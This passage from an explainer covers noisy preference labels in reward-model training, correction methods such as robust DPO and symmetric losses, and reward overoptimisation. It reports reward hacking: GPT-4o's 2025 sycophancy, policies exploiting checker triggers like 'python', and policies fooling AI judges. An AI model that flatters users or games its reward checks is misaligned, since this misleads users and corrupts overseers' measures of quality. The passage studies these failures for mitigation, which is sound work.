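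If the flip rate varies only with the prompt, the reward model still ranks the answers to each prompt in the right order, unless most raters choose wrongly, for instance because the false answer sounds better. In that case the order reverses. Even when the order is right, noise shrinks the difference in reward between answers. With flip rates of 5 percent for cooking questions and 40 percent for medical ones, a true preference of 90 percent gives a reward gap of 1.82 in cooking and 0.32 in medicine, so a policy trained on these rewards has less to gain from better medical answers.

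### What happens when researchers add noise

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated how much better one answer was than another on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3. Their method learns thresholds that divide the gap between two answers' rewards into seven bands, one for each rating. They replaced between 25 and 100 percent of the ratings with random ones and tested the models on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two public collections of answer pairs with a known winner. The table shows the average share of pairs in which a model scored the winner higher.

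| Ratings randomised | Preferences reversed (expected) | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

Replacing a rating with a random one often leaves the preference unchanged. If the original rating favoured A, three of the seven possible replacements still favour A, one is a tie and three favour B. Randomising half of the ratings therefore reverses only about 21 percent of the preferences, which is much milder than flipping half of them. When all the ratings are random, wins and losses are equally likely, and the model can do no better than chance.

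The researchers used one random seed throughout, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The RewardBench score stayed at 0.846 even when they moved every rating one level up or down at random. This is limited evidence of robustness, because a one-level move can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverse it.

In another experiment, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a large reward model in place of human raters. The model scored 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the researchers arranged the answers into 300,000 pairs. In one version of the data, the answer with the higher score always won. In the other, they drew the winner at random using the Bradley-Terry probability, which changed 33.6 percent of the labels but had little effect on the trend they were studying.

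They then trained smaller reward models on growing portions of each version. Each reward model picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts, and the large model scored the picks. In both versions, the best score a reward model could achieve rose very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest model, this rule explained 99 percent of the variation without noise and 95 percent with it.

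Reward models may not cope with other datasets in which a third of the labels are wrong, because the flips here fell mostly on pairs of nearly equal quality. Labels are flipped 45 percent of the time when two answers' scores differ by 0.2, but only 5 percent of the time when they differ by 3. The Bradley-Terry formula already allows for this kind of randomness, so the flips don't shrink the estimated gaps between scores. Over many similar pairs, the noisy labels even contain information that noiseless ones lack, because the share of flipped labels shows how close the answers are in quality.

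Im and Li show in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) that the harm from uniform flips also depends on how distinct the preferred answers are. Their analysis assumes that a language model represents the two kinds of case as two clusters of points. If the clusters are tight and far apart, a model trained on enough data makes almost no mistakes until the flip rate is close to 50 percent. If they overlap, the amount of data needed grows at least in proportion to 1 / (1 − 2e)², where e is the flip rate. This factor is 2.8 at a flip rate of 20 percent and 25 at 40 percent.

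Im and Li tested this on artificial data and on statements that either express or reject a personality trait. Inside the model, the two kinds of statement were on average 18 units apart for one trait and 5 for another. More labels could be flipped on the first trait before accuracy fell. A smaller language model, which separated the statements less, tolerated less noise. But judging statements about one trait is much simpler than comparing two long answers, so the flip rates these models tolerated probably don't apply to chatbots.

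Im and Li expect their result to hold even if each case has its own flip rate, with the average rate in place of e. This can be right only if the rates are unrelated to the content. In the length example, the order reversed even though the average rate was 20 percent.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) treats the policy as its own reward model, scoring an answer by how much more likely the policy is to write it than the starting model was. Training puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices more probable.

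Let L(chosen, rejected) be the usual penalty for the recorded order of two answers, and L(rejected, chosen) the penalty if the order were the other way round. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace the usual penalty with

corrected penalty = [(1 − e) × L(chosen, rejected) − e × L(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2e)

This formula is the correction for yes-or-no labels described earlier, which Natarajan also worked on, with both error rates equal to e. It also works for separate reward models.

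With e at 20 percent, the weights are 1.33 for the recorded order and −0.33 for the opposite one. In the example about South Africa's president, the reward gap was 1.8, and the penalties were 0.15 for the correct order and 1.95 for the reverse. The corrected penalty is −0.45 if the recorded winner is right and 2.55 if the choice was flipped. The average is 0.8 × (−0.45) + 0.2 × 2.55, or 0.15, the same as the penalty with clean labels.

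As with diagnosis codes, a model that memorises individual cases can keep lowering the corrected loss. At an error rate e of 20 percent, the gradient that widens the gap between two responses' scores never falls below a third of the largest gradient possible in ordinary training.

Label smoothing avoids this by adding the second term instead of subtracting it, and by not dividing, but it shrinks the gaps further. If flips have already reduced a true preference of 90 percent to 74 percent, smoothing reduces it to 64 percent, and the gap falls from 1.05 to 0.59.

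### Guessing the flip rate wrongly

In practice nobody knows e exactly. With the corrected penalty, the preference that the model learns is

(recorded share − guess) / (1 − 2 × guess)

The table shows the result for a true preference of 90 percent and a true flip rate of 20 percent, which give a recorded share of 74 percent.

| Guessed flip rate | Learned preference | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 1.05 |
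| 10% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 20% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 25% | 98% | 3.89 |
| 30% | Above 100% | No limit |

A guess that is too low leaves some of the shrinkage in place, while one that is too high exaggerates the gap. If the guess is above 26 percent, the formula gives a probability greater than 100 percent, and training pushes the two scores apart without limit. For a pair on which all careful raters agree, the recorded share is 80 percent, so any guess above 20 percent has this effect. Any guess below 50 percent preserves the order of the two answers, but in DPO a gap that grows without limit drives the policy's probability of the rejected answer toward zero relative to that of the chosen one.

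It is therefore safer to underestimate the flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues tune the rate by cross-validation, which means trying several values and testing each on held-out data. But the held-out choices contain flips too. A developer who picks the rate with the lowest ordinary penalty on those choices will tend to pick zero, because the uncorrected model predicts that A will win 74 percent of the time. Testing on a small set of checked pairs would be more reliable.

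### Penalties that need no flip rate

Nishimori and colleagues instead use *symmetric* losses, in which the penalties for the two possible orders always add up to the same number. One of these, the sigmoid loss, equals the probability that the model assigns to the opposite of the recorded choice. If the model scores the better response 1.8 higher than the other, the penalty is 0.14 when the recorded choice is correct and 0.86 when it is wrong, which add up to 1.

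If s is the penalty with the correct label, the average penalty under random flips is

(1 − e) × s + e × (1 − s) = (1 − 2e) × s + e

The model can't change the last term, and the first is the clean penalty multiplied by a constant. The model that does best on the noisy labels therefore also does best on the clean ones, and the developer doesn't need to know e. The sigmoid loss also limits the influence of any one pair. If the model favors one response by a gap of 10 and the label wrongly favors the other, the ordinary penalty is about 10, while the sigmoid loss is at most 1.

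The drawback of symmetric losses is that they don't recover the size of the reward gap between two answers. The average sigmoid loss is lowest when the gap is as large as possible, whether 60 or 99 percent of raters prefer one answer. Nishimori and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data, a reward that ranks answers correctly is enough to produce a policy better than the starting model, but that policy may not be the best one available.

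The first experiment trained reward models on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, in which the larger digit usually won. With 20 percent of the labels flipped, accuracy fell from 89.8 to 73.9 percent with the ordinary penalty, but only from 91.2 to 85.6 percent with the sigmoid loss. Uniform flips should not change the learned ranking when there is plenty of data, so the larger drop probably comes from memorisation during the 100 passes through the training set.

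They then trained a small language model on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets, flipping the preference labels on up to 40 percent of them. An AI judge compared the model's answers with reference answers, and the table shows how often the model's answer won.

| Method | HH-RLHF, no added flips | HH-RLHF, 20% | HH-RLHF, 40% | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 20% | UltraFeedback, 40% |
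|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 84.5% | 81.8% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 58.3% | 55.5% |
| Label smoothing | 84.3% | 80.8% | 79.7% | 60.2% | 56.8% | 54.4% |
| Corrected DPO | 84.4% | 81.6% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 58.1% | 55.2% |
| Sigmoid loss | 85.8% | 84.4% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 63.5% | 60.7% |

Corrected DPO did no better than ordinary DPO, even when the researchers gave it the exact share of pairs they had flipped. Chowdhury and colleagues had found it more robust than both ordinary DPO and label smoothing on film reviews and on Anthropic's data. The correction mainly restores the size of the reward gaps between responses, which may matter little when a judge only picks the better response, and one pass through the data gives the model little time to memorise wrong labels. The researchers also knew the exact rate only for the flips they added. If 10 percent of the original choices were already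 wrong, flipping 20 percent of the pairs would bring the total to 26 percent.

The sigmoid loss did better than ordinary DPO throughout. On UltraFeedback, it led by 3 points with no added flips and by about 5 points with 40 percent of pairs flipped, so resistance to the added noise accounts for only part of its lead.

### Leaving out labels that don't fit

A developer can also let the training method ignore suspicious labels. Pan and colleagues, who ran Cleanlab on the five preference datasets, designed a method called SelectiveRM that does this for single answers labelled good or bad. It repeats these steps during training:

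1. Compare each recorded label with the model's prediction for every answer in the batch. The cost of a match is the distance between the two answers in meaning, plus a penalty if the label and the prediction disagree.
2. Find the cheapest way of matching labels to predictions, but match only a set share of the labels, such as 80 percent.
3. Update the model using only the matched labels.

The method tends to leave out a "bad" label when the answer is very similar to others that the model scores highly, because such a label is hard to fit.

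With 20 percent of the training labels flipped, a reward model trained with Pan and colleagues' method explained 31 percent of the variation in the test labels on HelpSteer and 77 percent on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 9 and 64 percent under ordinary training. The method was slightly better than the best earlier ones, which reached 28 and 75 percent. Pan and colleagues argue that errors in preference data depend on the content of the answers, but the flips in their tests depended only on whether the label was good or bad.

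The developer also has to decide how many labels to leave out. The researchers used the share that Cleanlab flagged. That share is not an error rate, and using it on SHP would mean discarding almost half of the data.

### Sincere disagreement treated as noise

Suppose that 80 percent of users want blunt answers about a diagnosis and 20 percent want gentler ones. The minority's choices contradict most of the choices on similar prompts, so a method that discards the worst-fitting fifth of the labels will mostly discard theirs. The reward model will learn that blunt answers are always better. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes correct labels are more consistent with similar cases than wrong ones are, but the only failure they discuss is noise that resembles a consistent pattern.

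The other two remedies can also erase this minority. With a flip rate of 20 percent, the corrected penalty turns a recorded preference of 80 percent into (0.80 − 0.20) / 0.60, or 100 percent. A symmetric loss pushes the reward gap as wide as possible for any majority. Ordinary training keeps the preference at 80 percent, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39, and so preserves some evidence that a fifth of the users disagreed.

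A developer should correct only for choices that repeated ratings or fact-checks have shown to be mistakes. If the same people keep choosing gentler answers, the assumed flip rate should be lower, even if their choices look like noise.

### Testing on more realistic errors

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes flipping a fixed share of randomly chosen pairs as "a standard protocol", meant to represent annotations that are noisy, subjective or contradictory. Most of the experiments above use something similar. Uniform flips are the mildest kind of noise because they leave the overall ranking of the answers intact. A method can therefore do well on them and still learn from real raters that longer answers are better.

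Some recent methods allow for errors that depend on content. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) modifies DPO to estimate a separate chance of a flip for each pair, based on the content and the relationship between the two answers. But the recorded choices alone can't show how many of them flipped. A recorded share of 44 percent for the short answer could reflect what raters want, or it could be a true preference of 60 percent distorted by length. Distinguishing between these requires an assumption or better labels. *CleanRM* (2026), which gives each answer its own flip rates, adds a small amount of clean feedback.

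A few hundred checked pairs could be enough for the length example. The developer could take 200 factual questions where the shorter answer was right and 200 where the longer answer was right. If raters chose wrongly on 60 of the first group and 10 of the second, the error rates are 30 and 5 percent. Correcting the short answer's recorded 44 percent for these errors gives (0.44 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.30 − 0.05), or 60 percent, so the short answer is again the preferred one. This assumes that length misleads raters as often on matters of taste as on matters of fact, an assumption the developer can't check in the same way.

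## Optimising a model against a flawed reward

Even a carefully corrected reward model keeps some errors, and the harm they do depends on how the developer uses its scores. A hospital that uses a flawed risk score ranks existing patients, whose health doesn't change to raise their scores. But training a policy against a reward model makes it write more new answers of whatever kind scores well, including those the reward model overrates. With enough optimisation, this leads to *overoptimisation*, in which the reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

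### Picking the best of 100 answers

The simplest way to optimise against a score is *best-of-n sampling*. A model writes n answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the model writes 100 answers whose true quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the score measured quality perfectly, the developer would keep the best answer, whose quality would be about 2.5 on average.

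Now suppose the score is true quality plus an independent error with the same spread. The variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, and the top score averages 2.5 × 1.41, or 3.5. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread, so on average only half of that top score is quality, and the developer gets 1.8 instead of the expected 3.5.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. If quality and error both average zero and follow bell curves, then

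expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance. Under this formula, a higher score always means higher expected quality. Choosing from 10,000 answers instead of 100 would raise the top score from 3.5 to 5.4 and the quality from 1.8 to 2.7. The developer's disappointment grows, but the answers still get better.

### An error that the policy can enlarge

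The result changes when the error depends on something the policy controls, such as length. Suppose extra detail improves an answer at first, but too much makes the main point hard to find. With x extra paragraphs, true quality changes by 0.6x − 0.1x². The raters saw answers with at most two extra paragraphs, and the reward model learned to add 0.4 points for each extra paragraph.

| Extra paragraphs | Reward | True quality |
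|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 8 | 3.2 | −1.6 |

The raters made no mistakes here, and the reward model is accurate for the longest answers it was trained on. Its errors start when the policy writes answers longer than any the raters saw. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues had seen policies write very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

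Flattery can be worse, because the labels may be wrong from the start. If raters slightly prefer answers that praise them, the reward model will score compliments higher, and the policy can raise its reward by adding more of them. Scattered mistakes, such as a rater clicking the wrong button, don't have this effect. Nothing in the answers predicts them, so the policy has no pattern to learn.

### The 2022 experiments

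Measuring overoptimisation requires knowing the true quality of many answers, and human ratings on that scale are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human raters with a large reward model, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised answers for the smaller models' scores using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and checked the results with the gold model.

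They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This takes the logarithm of how much more likely the new policy is than the old one to write an answer, averaged over the new policy's answers. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 for the best of 100. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores followed two curves:

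best-of-n sampling: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α describes the early gains and β how quickly they turn into losses. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold score under best-of-n sampling would peak at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. It would fall back to zero at d = 5, while the smaller model's own score kept rising.

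The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it still fit when they tested it with up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training but did not overoptimise more.

The gold model's labels contained no errors, because the experiment defined its scores as the truth. The decline came entirely from small reward models that had learned imperfectly from a limited number of correct labels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that real training has another source of error, because people's choices may not match what they want.

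### What later experiments added

The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as DPO and found that the curve for reinforcement learning also described how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers. Correcting for length during training did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

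Over-optimisation also appears when people judge the answers. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) trained a policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Human evaluators found the policy better after 79 steps but much worse after 158, although its reward rose throughout. In a separate test scored by a gold model, adding 15 percent label noise to the reward models' training data lowered the scores of every training method.

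Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, also found that noisy preferences made the resulting policies substantially worse. They then tried removing doubtful labels from Anthropic's helpfulness data, without adding any noise. They trained one reward model on the full dataset and another on a subset half that size, containing pairs that a reward model could consistently fit easily. GPT-4 compared each resulting policy's answers with reference answers. The policy from the full dataset won 32 percent of the time and lost 25 percent, while the one from the subset won 41 percent and lost 22 percent. However, some of the discarded labels were probably sincere minority preferences.

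Aouad and colleagues worked out how far a developer should optimise with a given amount of data. In their theory, the greatest possible gain in true quality is

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), moving the policy further can't raise this limit. If p is 1 percent, that point is 7.6 for 100,000 comparisons and 9.9 for a million, so ten times as much data raises the greatest possible gain by only 14 percent. The experiments that support the theory used best-of-n sampling and an idealised form of reinforcement learning, without training an actual policy.

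The features a reward model relies on can matter as much as its data. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* compared an ordinary reward model with one designed to rely on fewer features. The researchers used test pairs in which the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and score was 0.49 for the ordinary model and 0.12 for the new one. They also used each model to pick the best of up to 405 answers. In one set of tests comparing three models, the ordinary model gave its picks the highest scores, but those picks received the lowest scores from a gold model, which served as the standard of quality.

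The human evidence for the new reward model is more limited. Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers and preferred the policy trained with it 51 percent of the time and the untrained starting model 31 percent. With so few pairs, chance could explain the difference. The comparison also doesn't show whether the new reward model was better than an ordinary one, since it only tested the policy against the starting model.

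### How ChatGPT became a flatterer

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal,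 which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' response was positive, a decision it later described as the wrong call.

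OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction more heavily. In the fuller account, it said it would add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models early, and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release even when user trials look good.

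These are OpenAI's own accounts, and the company calls its explanation an early assessment. It did not report an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery that signal caused.

### Comparing approval with the cost of care

The episode resembles the risk score that used the cost of care as a measure of need.

| | Cost for need | Approval for quality |
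|---|---|---|
| What the developer wanted | Patients who need more care | Answers that serve the user well |
| What the data recorded | Money spent on care | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks |
| Where the two differ | Ill patients who receive less care | Answers that please but mislead |
| Tests that looked good | Accuracy of the predicted costs | Standard evaluations and a user trial |
| What revealed the fault | Chronic conditions and blood tests | Expert testers' doubts, then public use |
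| What changed | A label that included health | A rollback, then new tests |

The data were accurate in both cases, so neither more data nor a correction for random errors would have helped. The user trial and the test of predicted costs both failed because they measured success by something very close to the flawed label.

The comparison is imperfect. The cost algorithm only predicted spending, and patients could not raise their scores by learning what it rewarded. GPT-4o's training, however, changed its answers to win more approval. In that respect, GPT-4o is closer to the Medicare plans that search old charts for conditions that increase their payments. Cost was also the algorithm's only label, while thumbs ratings were one of several signals used to train GPT-4o, and the fault came partly from how those signals were balanced.

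Black patients also lost places in a programme because of a label they had no part in choosing, whereas the users who clicked thumbs-up were often the ones being flattered, so they had less reason to complain. Researchers could check patients' need against their blood pressure, but OpenAI had no comparable measurement of how well an answer served someone who had asked for personal advice.

### When a program gives the reward

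Mathematics and coding tasks seem to avoid the problem of a flawed reward, because a program can check the answer. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the policy receives a reward of 1 if its final answer matches an answer key or its code passes a set of tests, and 0 if not. In the most common version, the policy writes several answers to each problem, and training makes those that scored above the group's average more likely.

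These checkers make mistakes too. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of them in *Checking the Checkers*. Programs that compare answers with a key rarely accept wrong answers but often reject right ones, for instance when the answer is written as 0.5 and the key has 1/2. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5 percent were correct. Tests of code tend instead to accept wrong solutions. In a sample from a standard set of programming tasks, an attacker who kept trying found a wrong solution that passed the tests for 28.5 percent of the tasks.

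Language models that act as checkers also tend to accept too many wrong answers, and some can be made to accept an answer that consists only of a colon. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker accepted 89.6 percent of correct answers (its sensitivity) and rejected 100 percent of wrong ones (its specificity), while a language model accepted 83.8 percent of correct answers and rejected 66.4 percent of wrong ones.

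If a checker's errors depend only on whether the answer is right, then

average reward for right answers − average reward for wrong answers = sensitivity + specificity − 1

This is the same quantity that appeared in the corrections for diagnosis codes. It is 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model, which therefore gives roughly half the signal of a perfect checker. In theory, a policy learns more slowly as this number shrinks, learns nothing when it reaches zero, and learns to give wrong answers when it is negative.

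A checker's errors can also change during training. In one set of tests that Gupta and Joshi describe, the specificity of a language model judging answers without an answer key fell from 68 to 17 percent as the models writing the answers became stronger. A developer may therefore measure a checker's accuracy on a weak model's obvious mistakes and then use it on a strong model's convincing ones.

Some methods use no answer key and instead reward whichever answer the policy gives most often. In one such run, He and colleagues (2026) found that the share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 percent within 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. The policy was becoming more consistent, which raised the reward whether or not its answers were correct.

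### Conflicting results on how much error training tolerates

Some experiments suggest that a model can learn even when many of its rewards are wrong. Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for 40 percent of the questions, and their model still went from solving 4.8 percent of a set of mathematics problems to 72.0 percent, compared with 75.9 percent with correct rewards. It learned nothing when half of the rewards were reversed, as the theory predicts. Plesner and colleagues (2026) concluded that an imperfect checker is good enough. But Zhu and Kang (2026) called noisy data "destructive" to this kind of training, and El Mansouri and colleagues (2026) found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points from random errors.

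Gupta and Joshi argue that most of these results are consistent once we account for the kind of error. Lv and colleagues reversed rewards at random. Zhu and Kang replaced answers in the key with wrong answers the model had given, so training reinforced mistakes it already tended to make. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10 percent of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A standard correction for noisy labels failed here, even with the true error rates.

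The training set-up matters too. El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed time, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model but without *clipping*, a common limit on how much one update can change the policy. Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points. However, the set-up doesn't explain everything. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, one model collapsed when only 30 percent of the rewards were reversed, although the theory predicts it should merely have learned more slowly.

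Reward errors are much more dangerous when a policy can learn to trigger them. Egashira and colleagues (2026) trained a model on arithmetic with a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model's final accuracy was 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent when trained with a correct checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it, because doing so earned too little reward. In another experiment, the checker was a language model that rewarded phrases typical of careful reasoning, and 94 percent of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:".

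The checker's error rate before training is a poor guide to this risk. A loophole that the starting model uses once in a thousand answers hardly affects the checker's measured accuracy, but those answers always score well, so training makes them more common. Not every loophole gets worse, though. When C. Zhang (2026) trained a model with incomplete code tests, the share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps.

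### Why random rewards seemed to work

Shao and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards that had nothing to do with its answers, and its accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems rose by 21.4 percentage points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. The gain from random rewards is surprising because they should have produced no learning. They had little effect on two other families of models or made them worse.

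Shao and colleagues think clipping favours whatever the model already does often. This model often reasons by writing code, which works well on mathematics, so training that only strengthened this habit would still raise its accuracy.

Wu and colleagues (2026) suspect that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, it could complete 54.6 percent of them, while a model from another family could complete 3.8 percent. On new problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Chen and colleagues (2026) disagree with both this explanation and the one based on clipping. They calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains, and they report gains in models from other families, which they attribute to the strength of the starting model.

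Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. Prior exposure to the problems probably explains part of the gain, since the gain largely vanished on a newer competition, but it can't easily explain improvements in models that had not memorised the test. Whatever the cause, a developer whose model improves can't assume that the reward was right. The developer could measure how much of the improvement came from the reward by training a second copy on random rewards and testing both copies on problems written after the model was built.

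### Limiting how far the policy moves

The usual defence against overoptimisation is to penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point, or to stop training early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting point, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

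A limit on distance also applies equally to good and bad changes. Suppose the starting model flatters the user in 5 percent of its answers. A policy that always flatters, but is otherwise unchanged, has a KL divergence of log(1 / 0.05), or 3.0. Picking the best of 100 answers has a higher divergence, 3.6, so a limit that allows this useful amount of optimisation also allows constant flattery.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* presents a more selective method, meant to keep the policy to the kinds of answer that the reward model's training data cover. In the human evaluation, its policy kept improving after ordinary training had begun to make the policy worse. The method should help with the eight-paragraph answers in the earlier example, because they were longer than anything the raters had seen, but it would help less with flattery that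 the raters saw and liked.

### Collecting fresh labels

Another remedy is to pause training, have people compare the policy's latest answers, and train a new reward model on their comparisons. Raters would then see the eight-paragraph answers and could reject them. Gao and colleagues estimated that, if α and β stayed constant, splitting the same total distance into k rounds would add β × d × log k to the gold score, so each doubling of the number of rounds would add the same amount.

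Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF using small models, with a larger reward model in place of people. Overoptimisation generally shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and for most methods the gains levelled off after three rounds. Training each new reward model on the labels from every round so far worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was reliable but limited how far it could improve, while policies that carried on from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

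Fresh labels correct only the mistakes that raters can recognise. Fresh thumbs-up clicks would have done little to correct GPT-4o's flattery, because users liked the flattering answers.

### Using several reward models

A developer can also average the scores of several reward models, or use the lowest score, so that a policy has to score well with all of them. In the best-of-100 example, selecting by one flawed score raised quality by 1.8 standard deviations. Averaging nine scores with independent errors would raise it by 2.4, close to the 2.5 from a perfect score.

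But the errors of different models are rarely independent. Kohli (2026) found that nine leading AI judges were worth only about two independent votes. If this held for the nine scores in the example, the average would yield about 2.0. Averaging would not reduce any bias that all nine shared.

Zhang and colleagues instead train two reward models with a variant of co-teaching, in which each model selects the other's training cases. The DPO version, which trains two policies this way, had an average win rate of 76.3 percent across three tasks and three noise levels, compared with 71.6 percent for the best alternative. The noise was random flips, the kind of error that two models are unlikely to share.

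### Checking outcomes that nobody optimised

None of these remedies shows whether the policy has improved. To find out, the developer needs a measure not used in training, such as whether a program keeps working when people use it or whether a fact-checker can confirm an answer. To test for flattery, the developer could give the model the same weak business plan many times, sometimes as the user's own and sometimes as a stranger's, and compare the model's assessments.

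A second AI judge may not be independent enough to catch a policy that exploits the first. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, policies trained against a judge that reasoned before scoring also fooled the stronger judge meant to measure their true quality. The policies won 89.6 percent of comparisons on a creative writing test.

Using a trusted measure during training can help, but it has to be used often. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty checker with a correct one at regular intervals. Every tenth step was enough when the loophole had only stalled learning, but preventing a collapse required the correct checker on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction also calls for caution. Long-term satisfaction may well be a better signal than a thumbs-up, but once the company trains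 on it, it can no longer serve as an independent check.

A check also loses value when the developer uses it to choose between models. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model and keeps the one that does best on a test as noisy as the score in the first example. On average, that version will appear 2.6 standard deviations better than the typical version but will really be 1.3 better. The developer therefore needs one more test, used only on the chosen version.
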